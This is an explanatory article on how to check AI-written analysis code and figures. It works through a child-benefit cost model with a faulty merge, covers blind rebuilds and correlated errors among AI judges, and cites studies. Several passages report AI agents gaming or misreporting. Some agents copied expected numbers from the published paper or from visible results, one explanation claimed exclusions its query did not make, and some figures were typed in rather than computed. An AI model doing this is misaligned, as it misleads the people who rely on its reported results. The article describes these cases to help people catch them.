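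If rerunning the code gives the reported numbers, the assistant didn't make them up while writing the text or take them from an earlier version of the program, but they can still be wrong. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured how often a program that runs gives a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions with data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. With up to three attempts per question, nearly all the programs ran, but about one in five of their answers was wrong. A program can use the wrong population without producing an error message, and showing the model its error messages made no difference. It got 69 of 90 answers right both with the messages and when Necula simply sent the question again.

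Wrong answers of this kind are common. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 failed attempts by an AI data-analysis system. The system returned a normal-looking result with no warning in 405 of them.

### A child benefit at twice its cost

Suppose a state legislator asks an AI assistant what a new child benefit would cost. The state would pay $2,000 a year for each child in families below an income limit, and 112,000 families qualify.

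| Children in family | Families | Children | Benefit per family | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,000 | 48,000 | $2,000 | $96 million |
| 2 | 40,000 | 80,000 | $4,000 | $160 million |
| 3 | 24,000 | 72,000 | $6,000 | $144 million |
| Total | 112,000 | 200,000 | | $400 million |

The legislator also wants to see the cost by the age of the child. The assistant has one file of families and another of children, so it merges them:

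```
families["benefit"] = 2000 * families["n_children"]
merged = families.merge(children, on="family_id")
total = merged["benefit"].sum()
```

The merged table has one row per child, and each row carries the whole family's benefit. A family with three children appears three times with $6,000 each time, so it adds $18,000 to the total instead of $6,000. The program therefore computes:

48,000 × $2,000 + 80,000 × $4,000 + 72,000 × $6,000 = $848 million

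Nothing in the output looks odd. The costs by age add up to $848 million, and a rerun gives $848 million again.

### Trace the headline number back

The checker uses the map in the package to find the line of code that produces the quoted figure, then works backwards to the raw data. Here the last line adds up the column "benefit" in the table "merged", so the checker has to find out what each row represents and what the column measures. Each row is a child, but the column measures a family's benefit, so the sum is wrong. Someone who can read these three lines can find the error without running them.

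Tracing takes longer in a program of a thousand lines, but the checker can quickly test whether the figure is calculated at all by lowering the benefit from $2,000 to $1,000 and rerunning the code. The total should halve. If it stays at $848 million, the assistant has typed the number in.

Alexander planted this kind of fault in a finished project by typing in a wrong headline result. Seven AI graders gave the original an average of 95 percent and the altered copy 92. Some of them may have noticed the mistake and taken off only a point or two, because the grade covered 26 criteria. But someone who saw only the 92 would have had no reason to doubt the headline result.

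Software can do some of the tracing. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a tool that recomputes the numbers in an agent's paper from their code while the agent is still writing. In its tests, agents that received an error message corrected the number instead of defending it. The check has to run automatically, because agents may not use it even if they know about it. All the planted errors were in numbers already linked to working code, so the tests don't show what happens to a figure the agent never linked to a calculation.

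### Count the rows before and after each merge

A merge joins two tables using a shared column, called a key, such as a family's ID number. Before running a merge, the checker should write down how many rows the result should have. *Merges and Joins* (2026), a guide by the *Journal of Political Economy*'s data editor, recommends first checking whether each key value appears only once in each table. If an ID appears once in one table and three times in the other, the merged table has three rows for it. If it appears three times in both, the merged table has nine, one for every possible pair.

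Yan and colleagues describe an AI system that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without a key, pairing every entry in one with every entry in the other, and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In another task, a merge silently dropped a whole year of data.

Extra rows are the more common problem, according to UCLA's *How can I merge multiple files in Stata?*. They are also harder to notice, because wrongly combined rows leave no missing values. Stata's *Merging data, part 1* (2011) explains that when rows wrongly fail to match, the missing values usually cause trouble in later calculations, so the analyst goes back and finds the mistake.

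In the child benefit model, the merge takes the table from 112,000 rows to 200,000. A checker who expected one row per family will question the new count, but one who only asks whether it looks familiar may approve it, because 200,000 is also the correct number of eligible children. It is safer to ask what one row represents and whether every column describes that thing. Here each row represents a child, but the benefit column describes a family. The assistant can fix the error by adding up the benefits before the merge or by giving each child's row $2,000.

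A merged table can also have the right number of rows but the wrong pairs. In the statistics program Stata, the command "merge m:m" pairs rows that share a key in the order they appear. The JPE Data Editor gives the example of a firm with three employees and three contracts. The command pairs Alice with contract C-001 only because both come first in their files, and reversing the contract file pairs her with C-003 instead. Either way, the table has three rows, and Stata marks all of them as matched. Checking a few rows against the original records would expose the error.

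Yan and colleagues built a system that makes some of these checks automatically. For example, it refuses to run a merge without a key unless the agent confirms that it wants every combination of rows. Mistakes in transforming data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent of delivered answers, while mistakes in choosing data fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent. A program can count rows much more easily than it can detect that a file contains the wrong families. The new system differed from the old one in other ways, so the checks may not explain the whole improvement.

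### Check units and weights

An estimate can be wrong by a factor of 12 because the code treats a yearly payment as monthly, or by a factor of 1,000 because one column is in thousands of dollars. To find such errors, the checker writes the unit beside each term in the final calculation:

$2,000 per child × 200,000 children = $400 million

Multiplying dollars per child by the number of children gives dollars, because the children cancel. The faulty code instead adds up dollars per family across children. Those units don't cancel, so the result can't be a cost. A checker can notice this without knowing how many families qualify.

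In Necula's tests, once the programs ran and selected the right data, the two main remaining errors were wrong units and answers in the wrong form, such as a list where the question asked for one number. Percentages are easy to get wrong. If unemployment rises from 4 to 5 percent, that is a rise of 1 percentage point, or 25 percent, and a speech could use either figure. Necula's first round of tests also marked many correct answers as wrong because the instructions hadn't said how to write units and rankings. With clearer instructions, one group's score rose by 23 points. A checker who finds a mismatch should therefore make sure that both figures use the same unit before calling it an error.

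Weights matter in survey data because each family stands for many others. Suppose the assistant had a survey of 1,120 eligible families, each representing 100. The weights should add up to 112,000. If the code ignores them, the benefit appears to cost $4 million, which is implausibly low. After the faulty merge, the weights add up to 200,000, another sign that families appear more than once.

A missing weight is much harder to notice in an average. Surveys often include extra members of small groups, so a survey might have equal numbers of one-, two- and three-child families. Without weights, the average benefit would be $4,000 per family instead of the correct $3,571, and both figures look reasonable.

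### Test totals against official figures

The state has 500,000 children. Even if all of them qualified, the benefit would cost $1,000 million, so a careful legislator might use that as a ceiling. The faulty estimate of $848 million would pass this check, because the ceiling is two and a half times the correct cost and the error multiplies the cost by only 2.12.

Dividing the total by something the checker knows gives a stricter test.

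| Test | Faulty model | Correct model | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with $1,000 million, the cost for all children | $848 million | $400 million | No, both are below it |
| Divide by $2,000 to get the number of children | 424,000 | 200,000 | Yes, only 200,000 are eligible |
| Take that number as a share of the state's children | 85 percent | 40 percent | Probably, if the benefit is for poorer families |
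| Divide by the 112,000 families | $7,571 each | $3,571 each | Yes, the largest families get only $6,000 |

Each of these takes a minute with a calculator. Dividing by $2,000 is especially useful because it converts a dollar total that few people can judge into a number of children that a state agency can confirm. The count used for comparison should come from outside the model, because if the assistant takes it from the merged file, the same mistake may affect both numbers.

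A total that matches an official figure can still be wrong, because two errors may cancel out. If the assistant had also dropped a little more than half of the eligible families when it read the file, its total would have been close to $400 million. The checker should therefore count rows even when the total looks right.

### Try extreme inputs

A checker can also test a program with inputs for which the answer is already known, but the obvious choices may not reveal the error. The faulty program correctly returns zero when the benefit is zero, and its total correctly doubles when the benefit doubles. It also gives the correct cost for a test file containing only one-child families, because each family then has just one row.

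A test file with a single family of three children exposes the error. The answer should be $6,000, but the program returns $18,000. A good test file includes the cases a program could mishandle, such as a family with several children, a person with two jobs or a county whose name changed.

The checker can also remove the income limit so that every family qualifies. The cost should then be exactly $1,000 million, but the faulty program returns $2,120 million if the state's other families have the same mix of sizes. The error now pushes the result above the ceiling, which it did not do in the normal run, because the correct cost equals the ceiling instead of being far below it.

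Sometimes the checker doesn't know the exact answer but knows which way a change should move the result. Raising the income limit, for example, can't make the benefit cheaper. The error in the housing model was found in a similar way, when looser building rules appeared to reduce output.

The data are worth checking in the same way. Printing the lowest, highest and most common values in each column takes one line of code per file. This can show a child aged 140, a negative income or a suspicious number of people aged exactly 99.

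### Compare the code with the text

*SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether AI models can find conflicts between papers and their code. It distinguishes three kinds of conflict, which the table applies to the child benefit.

| Conflict | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The two differ | Families with incomes below $60,000 qualify | The limit is $65,000 |
| The text leaves something out | No mention of a maximum | Families receive money for at most three children |
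| The code leaves something out | Families already receiving another credit don't qualify | No line removes them |

Omissions are hard to see in code, so it helps to check the text against the code and the code against the text. The checker lists every statement in the text about whom the model counts, what it excludes and how it adjusts the numbers, then looks for the code that implements each one. Next, for every line of code that drops rows or changes values, the checker looks for the sentence that describes it.

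AI-written explanations need this check too. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that says it excluded trial accounts, although its query includes them. Someone who reads only the explanation will believe the accounts were excluded.

Alexander also tested this by deleting the latitude adjustment from an earthquake model but leaving its description in the paper. The average mark fell from 95 to 90. GPT-6 Sol took off 15 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the altered copy 100 percent.

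*SciCoQA* doesn't count a wrong default setting as a conflict if the user can change it to the one in the paper. That is reasonable for research software, which other people will run with their own settings. But someone checking a cost estimate should count a wrong default, because the headline number may have come from it.

Code can follow the method described in the text and still mislabel the data. In one published study, the code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-Bench*, report that the main findings changed significantly after reanalysts fixed the error. To find such a mistake, a checker can compare the number of people in each group before and after running the line that defines the groups.

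### How well people and AI systems find errors

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) reports a randomized trial held at seven events in 2024. The 288 researchers worked in 103 teams, and each team had seven hours to try to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose robustness checks. The organizers already knew of errors in some of the papers, including faulty merges and badly defined variables.

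Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT however they liked. People in the AI-led teams were supposed to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper, the data or the code themselves, which put them in much the same position as a non-expert user.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
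| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

In the trial, a major error was one that could have affected the claim, whether or not it did. Teams using ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, although they reproduced the results about as often. The trial doesn't establish why, but people may have trusted ChatGPT's reading of the code too much, or spent time on prompts that they would otherwise have spent on the files.

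Every group missed most of the errors the organizers knew about, and teams missed 85 percent on average. The trial's estimates imply that even the human-only teams missed nearly 80 percent. The participants were mostly trained researchers with a full day for one paper, so one careful reader finding no errors is weak evidence that the code is correct.

The AI results are out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 percent. The 2024 trial's 37 percent was a share of papers rather than of single results, so a closer comparison is the share of papers with every task right, which was 78 percent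 for Claude Code and 36 percent for Codex. The papers come from political science, sociology, psychology and communication, not economics.

SocSci-Repro-Bench tests whether an agent can run code, not whether it can find mistakes in it. Apart from ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that came out the same in three manual runs. An agent that ran the child benefit program and reported $848 million would get full marks.

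The ten impossible tasks lacked necessary data or code, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they had only the replication files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code was right only 63 percent of the time and Codex 90 percent, because they sometimes copied the expected number from the paper. When the instructions also encouraged them to look for results close to the published ones, Claude Code was right 70 percent of the time and Codex 60 percent. These percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, but anyone who asks an AI system to rerun a model should still not tell it the headline number.

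REPRO-Bench comes closer to testing whether agents can find errors. Hu and colleagues gave AI agents 112 social science papers with their data and code and asked them to score each paper from 1 (the main findings don't reproduce) to 4 (they reproduce fully). A 2 meant minor inconsistencies or errors in the code. The best existing agent chose the right score for 21.4 percent of the papers and an improved version did so for 36.6 percent, though these agents are now out of date. An agent that gave every paper a 4 would have been right 43 percent of the time, because 4 was the correct score for 48 of the papers.

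*PROBE* (2026), a more recent study of ordinary software, tested ten AI models on finding bugs in whole programs and compared their reports with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. The best model found 20.8 percent of those bugs. A panel of AI judges rated most of the other reported bugs as real too, so the low figure partly reflects a difference in what people and models notice. The models tended to report local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed code that didn't handle all its possible inputs. Policy models may be different, but the child benefit error isn't a local fault either. Each of the three lines does something sensible, and the mistake appears only when someone reads them together.

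### Whether people look harder when they dislike the result

A model's result may influence when a checker stops looking for errors. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested whether people are more likely to find a coding error when it produces a result they didn't expect. Their subjects were applicants for World Bank research positions who took a data test as part of the selection process.

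The applicants first read about six studies in which fitting lessons to pupils' level had raised test scores. They then analyzed data from an invented trial of the same idea in two states. In the data files, 99 was the documented code for a missing test score. The program's true effect was about zero, but applicants who treated the 99s as real scores found a large benefit in one state and a large harm in the other. Ferman and Finamor randomly chose which state each applicant analyzed first.

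Among applicants who had shown they could run a regression, 7.8 percent noticed the 99s when the mistake produced the expected benefit, and 8.8 percent did when it produced the surprising harm. A difference that small could easily be chance, and it was the only comparison Ferman and Finamor had planned in advance. They later added the answers for the other state, which made the estimate more precise. In the combined data, a surprising result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, or 18 percent. If surprise made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 5 percent of the time, so the evidence of a bias is only suggestive.

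The experiment gives much stronger evidence that people miss simple errors whatever the result. About nine in ten of these applicants failed to notice the 99s in the first state, though they were competing for a job and had the explanation in front of them. Better training didn't clearly protect applicants from the bias.

Ferman and Finamor tested how people check surprising results, not unwelcome ones. They conjecture that people may also check less carefully when a result supports their own view. If they are right, a supporter of the child benefit would be more likely to question the $848 million than an opponent who had always said the program would cost too much. A checker can guard against this by choosing the tests before seeing the total and running all of them regardless of what it is. Giving the files to someone who hoped for a different number also helps.

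## Building the model again without seeing the first version

A checker with no stake in the result can still miss an error, such as the faulty merge in the child benefit model, because reading code means following its author's reasoning. A programmer who rebuilds the model from only the sentence "pay $2,000 a year for each eligible child" has no reason to make the same merge. If that programmer makes a mistake, it will probably be a different one, and the two totals won't match.

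Re-implementation also catches omissions, because someone programming from the text will include a line that the first version left out, and the results will differ. It exposes vague wording too. A programmer has to decide whether "family income" means this year's income or last year's before the program will run, while a reader can miss that the term has several meanings.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports 23 attempts by Institute for Replication teams to rewrite papers' analyses. Three showed major differences, and another 10 showed minor ones. With so few attempts, the true rate of major differences could be anywhere from about 3 to 34 percent. Most of the teams weren't working blind, because the institute had asked them to study the original package first. Someone who has read the code may repeat its mistakes, so blind rebuilds might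 have found more differences.

### The procedure

The work has five steps:

1. A person approves a written specification that defines every term, names every data source and lists each figure the model should produce.
2. The second programmer, human or AI, gets the specification and the raw data, but not the first program, its results or the conversation that led to them.
3. That programmer writes new code and fills in the same list of figures.
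4. The checker compares the two lists cell by cell, including the intermediate figures.
5. For each difference, the checker finds the earliest figure where the programs part ways and works out why.

When people compare the original model with the rebuilt one, they are most likely to skip the intermediate figures. Suppose a state is considering free school lunches for pupils from poorer families, and both models estimate the cost at $144 million a year.

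| | Original program | Rebuilt program | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible pupils | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Lunches per school day | 250,000 | 200,000 | 200,000, because 80 percent of pupils eat a school lunch |
| School days | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| State's cost per lunch | $3.20 | $4.00 | $3.20, after 80 cents of federal money |
| Yearly cost | $144 million | $144 million | $115.2 million |

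The original program did not account for pupils who bring their own lunch, and the rebuilt one omitted the federal money. An exact match like this would be rare, but two errors can easily bring the totals close enough for a checker to attribute the difference to rounding.

A suspected cause is only a guess until the checker tests it by changing one thing in one program and running it again. If adding the 80 percent to the original program brings its lunches down to 200,000, then the missing 80 percent explains the difference in that row.

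Sometimes the two programs disagree because the specification is ambiguous, and neither is wrong. If it had said only "lunches for eligible pupils", 250,000 and 200,000 would both have been reasonable results. The person who approved the specification then has to decide which meaning the state intends, correct the wording and have both programs follow it.

### Forty-eight papers rebuilt by AI agents

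Kohler and colleagues automated this procedure in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. The Institute for Replication had already reproduced the printed results of all 48 papers in the study from the posted files, so if a rebuilt number differed, the researchers knew it wasn't because the original program no longer ran.

A language model first reads the paper and describes its data sources, filters, formulas and tables, leaving out all results. The researchers check the table descriptions for stray numerals. Another model copies each table, and the agent must fill in a blank version of it. A model also picks the least processed data files in the package, so the agent must repeat as much of the data preparation as possible.

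The agent gets the description, the blank tables and the data, and writes a separate Python program for each table. None of the original packages was written mainly in Python. In early versions of the system, agents that could see the results often copied them. The paper and the original code were on the same computer, outside the agent's folder, so the researchers searched the logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and repeated any run in which they confirmed a leak.

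Blinding doesn't stop an agent from making up a number, so another model searched the finished programs for results the code had not calculated. It cleared 293 of 335 runs. The other 42 had lower grades on average, so any invented numbers don't seem to have inflated the agents' grades.

To compare the results, a program matches the cells, checks whether their signs agree and measures each gap as a percentage. For regression coefficients, it also divides the gap by the original estimate's standard error, which measures that estimate's uncertainty. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

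The researchers tested seven agents, each combining an AI model with the software that runs it. For the best three, 85 to 91 percent of the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the original. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68 percent. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, put over 80 percent of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones. These figures leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce, about one in seven for the best agent.

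That threshold is loose for a check on code. A standard error measures how much an estimate might change with a new sample, but here both programs used the same data. If they also used the same method, their results should agree to the last printed digit. The strongest agents achieved this for a little over 40 percent of the coefficients they produced. Wallsten's second system did far better, but its task was easier because it started with assembled data.

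A mismatch may also come from the agent's inconsistency. Kohler's team had two agents rebuild 20 of the papers three times each. Between runs of the same agent, 25 to 32 percent of the coefficient comparisons differed by more than 1.96 standard errors (the share is about half in another version of the team's paper). A user who gets a different number from one rebuild should therefore run a second or third rebuild before concluding that the original is wrong. If the rebuilds also disagree with each other, the specification is probably unclear where they differ.

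### Where the differences came from

In the last step, a language model compares the original code with the rebuilt code for each cell that differs noticeably and describes what they do differently. It then looks for the cause. The paper may have left out an instruction, the extracted description may have dropped it, the agent may have ignored it, or the data may have been missing from the package.

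Vague papers were the largest source of differences, ahead of mistakes by the agents. One paper, for example, didn't say which number stood for Democrats in its data file. One agent guessed 100 and got a poor match, while another, working from the same description, correctly guessed 200. If both had guessed 100, they would have agreed with each other and been wrong.

People reviewed 53 of the flagged differences and confirmed that 49 (92 percent) were real. They agreed with the assigned cause in only 33 of those 49 cases (67 percent), were unsure about it in ten, and rejected it in six. Both percentages are rough because the cases came from just four short, hand-picked papers.

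People also struggle to agree on causes. Two people who judged the same 27 differences agreed on the cause of 13. Results also vary with the AI judge. On one set of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 33 percent to the rebuilding agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45 percent. The ranking of vague papers above agent mistakes is therefore less certain than the finding that the programs differed. A user can take a flagged difference seriously immediately, but should test the explanation by changing the code.

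### Whether separate programs make separate mistakes

Agreement between two programs is good evidence that their result is right only if they would have gone wrong in different ways. In the 1980s, some aircraft and railway control systems ran two programs written by separate teams and compared the outputs, on the assumption that the programs would seldom fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two American universities. The researchers gave each student the same specification for a simplified missile-defense system and told them not to discuss their programs with each other. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

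Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

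One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suspect that such faults arise because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the students did name much the same parts as difficult. The researchers don't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. Separating the programmers didn't prevent shared faults, and every one the researchers had analyzed turned up at both universities.

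Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest circle containing them. Programs in different languages also made this mistake. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

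Ron and colleagues still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs by taking a majority vote among three programs. More than half of the 387 came from one very unreliable program, which the other two programs in a trio could outvote. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs per million.

### What nine AI opinions are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information repeated opinions contain when their errors overlap. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help to predict the other's, and 1 if both are always wrong on the same questions. If each judge's error has variance σ², the variance of the average of n judges is

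(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The term (n − 1)ρ is there because each judge's errors overlap with those of the n − 1 others. An average of m fully independent judges would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine AI models from seven developers. On a test where the models chose the better of two answers, the panel was worth about two independent judges. Working backwards shows how strongly their errors must overlap:

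9 ÷ (1 + 8ρ) = 2, so 1 + 8ρ = 4.5 and ρ ≈ 0.44

That is the correlation Kohli measured. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula approaches 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.3, as n grows.

The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of these answers may be defensible. But people's errors overlapped less than the models' did. By Kohli's rough estimate, ten human judges were equivalent to four to six independent ones.

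Better models don't necessarily make mistakes that are more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a test of newer systems in which GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on more than 90 percent of the items but tended to miss the same ones.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
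| Kohli, choosing the better answer | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, the same six plus five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

For a yes-or-no question, overlap makes agreement much less reassuring. Suppose two AI systems each give the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. The chance that both are wrong is

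0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

The chance that both systems are wrong is 4 percent if their errors are independent and 11 percent if they have a correlation of 0.44. If the systems agree, the chance that both are wrong is 6 percent with independent errors and 13 percent with that correlation.

Agreement between two programs on a number is stronger evidence than agreement between two judges on a yes-or-no question. Judges who are both wrong must give the same answer, but two programs with unrelated bugs would almost never both print $115.2 million. When every cell matches, the checker can rule out nearly all unrelated mistakes, but not mistakes that both programs share, which the missile-defense experiments suggest are common.

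### Choosing the second builder

The second program should come from a different model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming contest problems and groups of five programs voted on the answers. Voting achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given when the group included different models, but only 24 percent when one model wrote all five programs. Most of the models were small or are now old, and contest problems are tidier than policy data, so these percentages may not carry over to a cost estimate.

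Rewording the request is a poor substitute. Mixing prompt styles gave 44 percent, compared with 42 percent for a single style. Changing the programming language helped a little more, giving 44 percent compared with 37 percent.

Using a model from a different company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Leading and small models shared far fewer, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's worth, but the eleven were slightly less accurate than GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting alone. In a rebuild, a weaker model will produce more false differences for someone to trace. A strong model from another company is the sensible first choice, and for a very important figure, a human programmer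 is worth the cost.

The second model also needs its own session and folder so that it can't see the first program or its results. It shouldn't have web access if the first result is already online. A new session of the same model meets these conditions but has the same tendencies, so it can't replace a different model.

A person has to approve the specification, because both models will rely on it. Approving it takes no knowledge of code. Before either model starts programming, it helps to ask each one separately to list the terms that could have more than one meaning. The person can then settle those terms in the specification.

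### What two matching programs cannot show

Both programs for the school lunches would reach $115.2 million once the checker had fixed their mistakes, and every cell would match. Each would take from the specification that 80 percent of eligible pupils eat a school lunch. Suppose that figure comes from a survey in a year when families had to pay. If lunches were free, more pupils would eat them. With 95 percent, the yearly cost would be

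250,000 × 0.95 × 180 × $3.20 = $136.8 million

The state would be $21.6 million short, and a third or fourth rebuild would repeat the same figure. Rebuilding would also miss a school district left out of the raw data file, or a specification that chose the wrong comparison group. To find such errors, someone has to check the specification's figures against their sources or test how much the answer changes under other reasonable choices.

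## Varying the choices that are not errors

An analyst could defend either 80 or 95 percent as the share of pupils who would eat a free school lunch. Nearly every model contains similar choices, such as which years to include or how to define the outcome. A robustness check can show whether the headline number depends heavily on one of them.

### How often published results hold up

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports 2,695 such checks by the Institute for Replication's teams, all reanalyses of statistically significant estimates, meaning estimates further from zero than chance alone would usually produce. The effect was still significant and in the same direction in 72 percent of the reanalyses, though the rate depended on what the team changed.

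| What the team changed | Still significant in the same direction | Reanalyses |
|---|---|---|
| Main independent variable | 78% | 160 |
| Control variables | 78% | 973 |
| Estimation method | 76% | 348 |
| Method of measuring uncertainty | 74% | 121 |
| Weights | 74% | 66 |
| Sample | 64% | 966 |
| Outcome variable | 45% | 96 |

The 45 percent rate for outcome variables is striking because many of the changes were small, such as sorting a continuous measure into categories. It is also the least certain of the low rates, because it is based on 96 reanalyses, all in economics, and several of them may come from the same paper.

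For a headline number, the size of the effect matters as well as its significance. The median reanalysis gave an effect 99 percent as large as the published one, so the changes didn't shrink effects in general. But only 69 percent of the reanalyses gave an effect between half and twice the published size. Another 16 percent gave an effect at least twice as large, 9 percent gave one half as large or smaller, and 6 percent gave one in the opposite direction.

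The teams with more coding experience found less robustness. They were also less likely to have picked a paper because they doubted it, so suspicion doesn't explain the difference. If highly experienced teams had checked every paper, the overall robustness rate would probably have been below 72 percent.

### Running many versions of one analysis

Suppose a job-training program has to raise participants' earnings by $1,000 a year to be worth its cost. The analyst can compare participants with rejected applicants or with other unemployed people, and measure earnings in the first year or the third. The analyst can also count people with no recorded income as earning nothing or leave them out. These three choices, with two options each, give eight versions of the analysis.

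| Comparison group | Year | Gain if missing incomes count as zero | Gain if the analyst leaves those people out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | First | $200 | $1,900 |
| Rejected applicants | Third | $100 | $1,700 |
| Other unemployed people | First | $500 | $2,300 |
| Other unemployed people | Third | $300 | $2,000 |

The analyst finds the choice that matters most by averaging the versions under each option and comparing the averages. The average gain is $275 when missing incomes are counted as zero and $1,975 when those people are left out, a difference of $1,700. The difference is only $300 for the choice of comparison group and $200 for the choice of year. Whether the program looks worthwhile therefore depends on how missing incomes are treated, so the state should find out why they are missing. Zero is right for people who were out of work, but not for people who took jobs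 in another state.

The average of all eight versions, $1,125, would be a poor headline number because no version comes close to it. An honest summary would give both ranges, $100 to $500 if the missing people are counted as earning nothing and $1,700 to $2,300 if they are left out.

Researchers call varying these choices together a multiverse analysis. Most published robustness tables change only one choice at a time, which can make a result look sturdier than it is. In "Growth in a Time of Debt", for example, the three main problems together lowered the estimate of average growth by far more than the sum of their separate effects.

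Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, measured how often published claims hold up when choices that are not errors are varied. Their AI agents ran 62,409 versions of the main analyses in 324 papers about natural experiments, which are events such as a rule change that affects some firms and not others. A version supported a paper's claim if its effect had the published direction and was significant at the 10 percent level. Among claims the agents could reproduce, the original version supported the claim 81 percent of the time. The share fell to 64 percent for versions with one choice changed and 47 percent for those with three or more.

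Across all the papers, on average, only 25 percent of versions supported the claim. That figure probably makes the research look worse than it is, because the agents found the original data or code for just 20 papers and had to rebuild the data for nearly all the others. For the claims the agents could reproduce, the average was 41 percent. That is still well below 72 percent, partly because most versions changed several choices at once and many used a stricter test of significance.

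In 16 percent of the papers that claimed an effect, a single choice decided the result, meaning that at least half of the versions supported the claim under one option and at most a tenth did under another. The definition of the outcome was the most influential choice more often than any other, which fits the low rate the Institute for Replication's teams found. But experts can also disagree about purely technical choices. For one paper about a law that states adopted at different times, Gao and Xiao tried three modern methods designed for that situation. The claim held in all of the versions using one method, 81 percent of those using another and 2 percent of those using the third.

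The share of versions that support a claim doesn't prove it true or false. A true claim can have a low share because some reasonable options add noise or measure something slightly different. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao applied a similar method to ten papers whose data they had. One paper's result was significant in 91 of 192 versions, but 90 of those also showed an effect before the action that was supposed to cause it. The assessments cost a median of $56 per paper and took about three hours of agent time.

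### AI agents as the many analysts

Another way to get many versions is to give many analysts the same data and question. Human studies of this kind need dozens of teams and can take years, so several groups tried it with AI agents in 2026.

AI agents disagree with one another, as people do. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found disagreements that persisted after an AI auditor had removed a third of the runs as invalid. Whether the agents vary as much as people depends on the system and on what one counts. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on whether immigration weakens support for social programs, and compared the results with those of 20 human teams.

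| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
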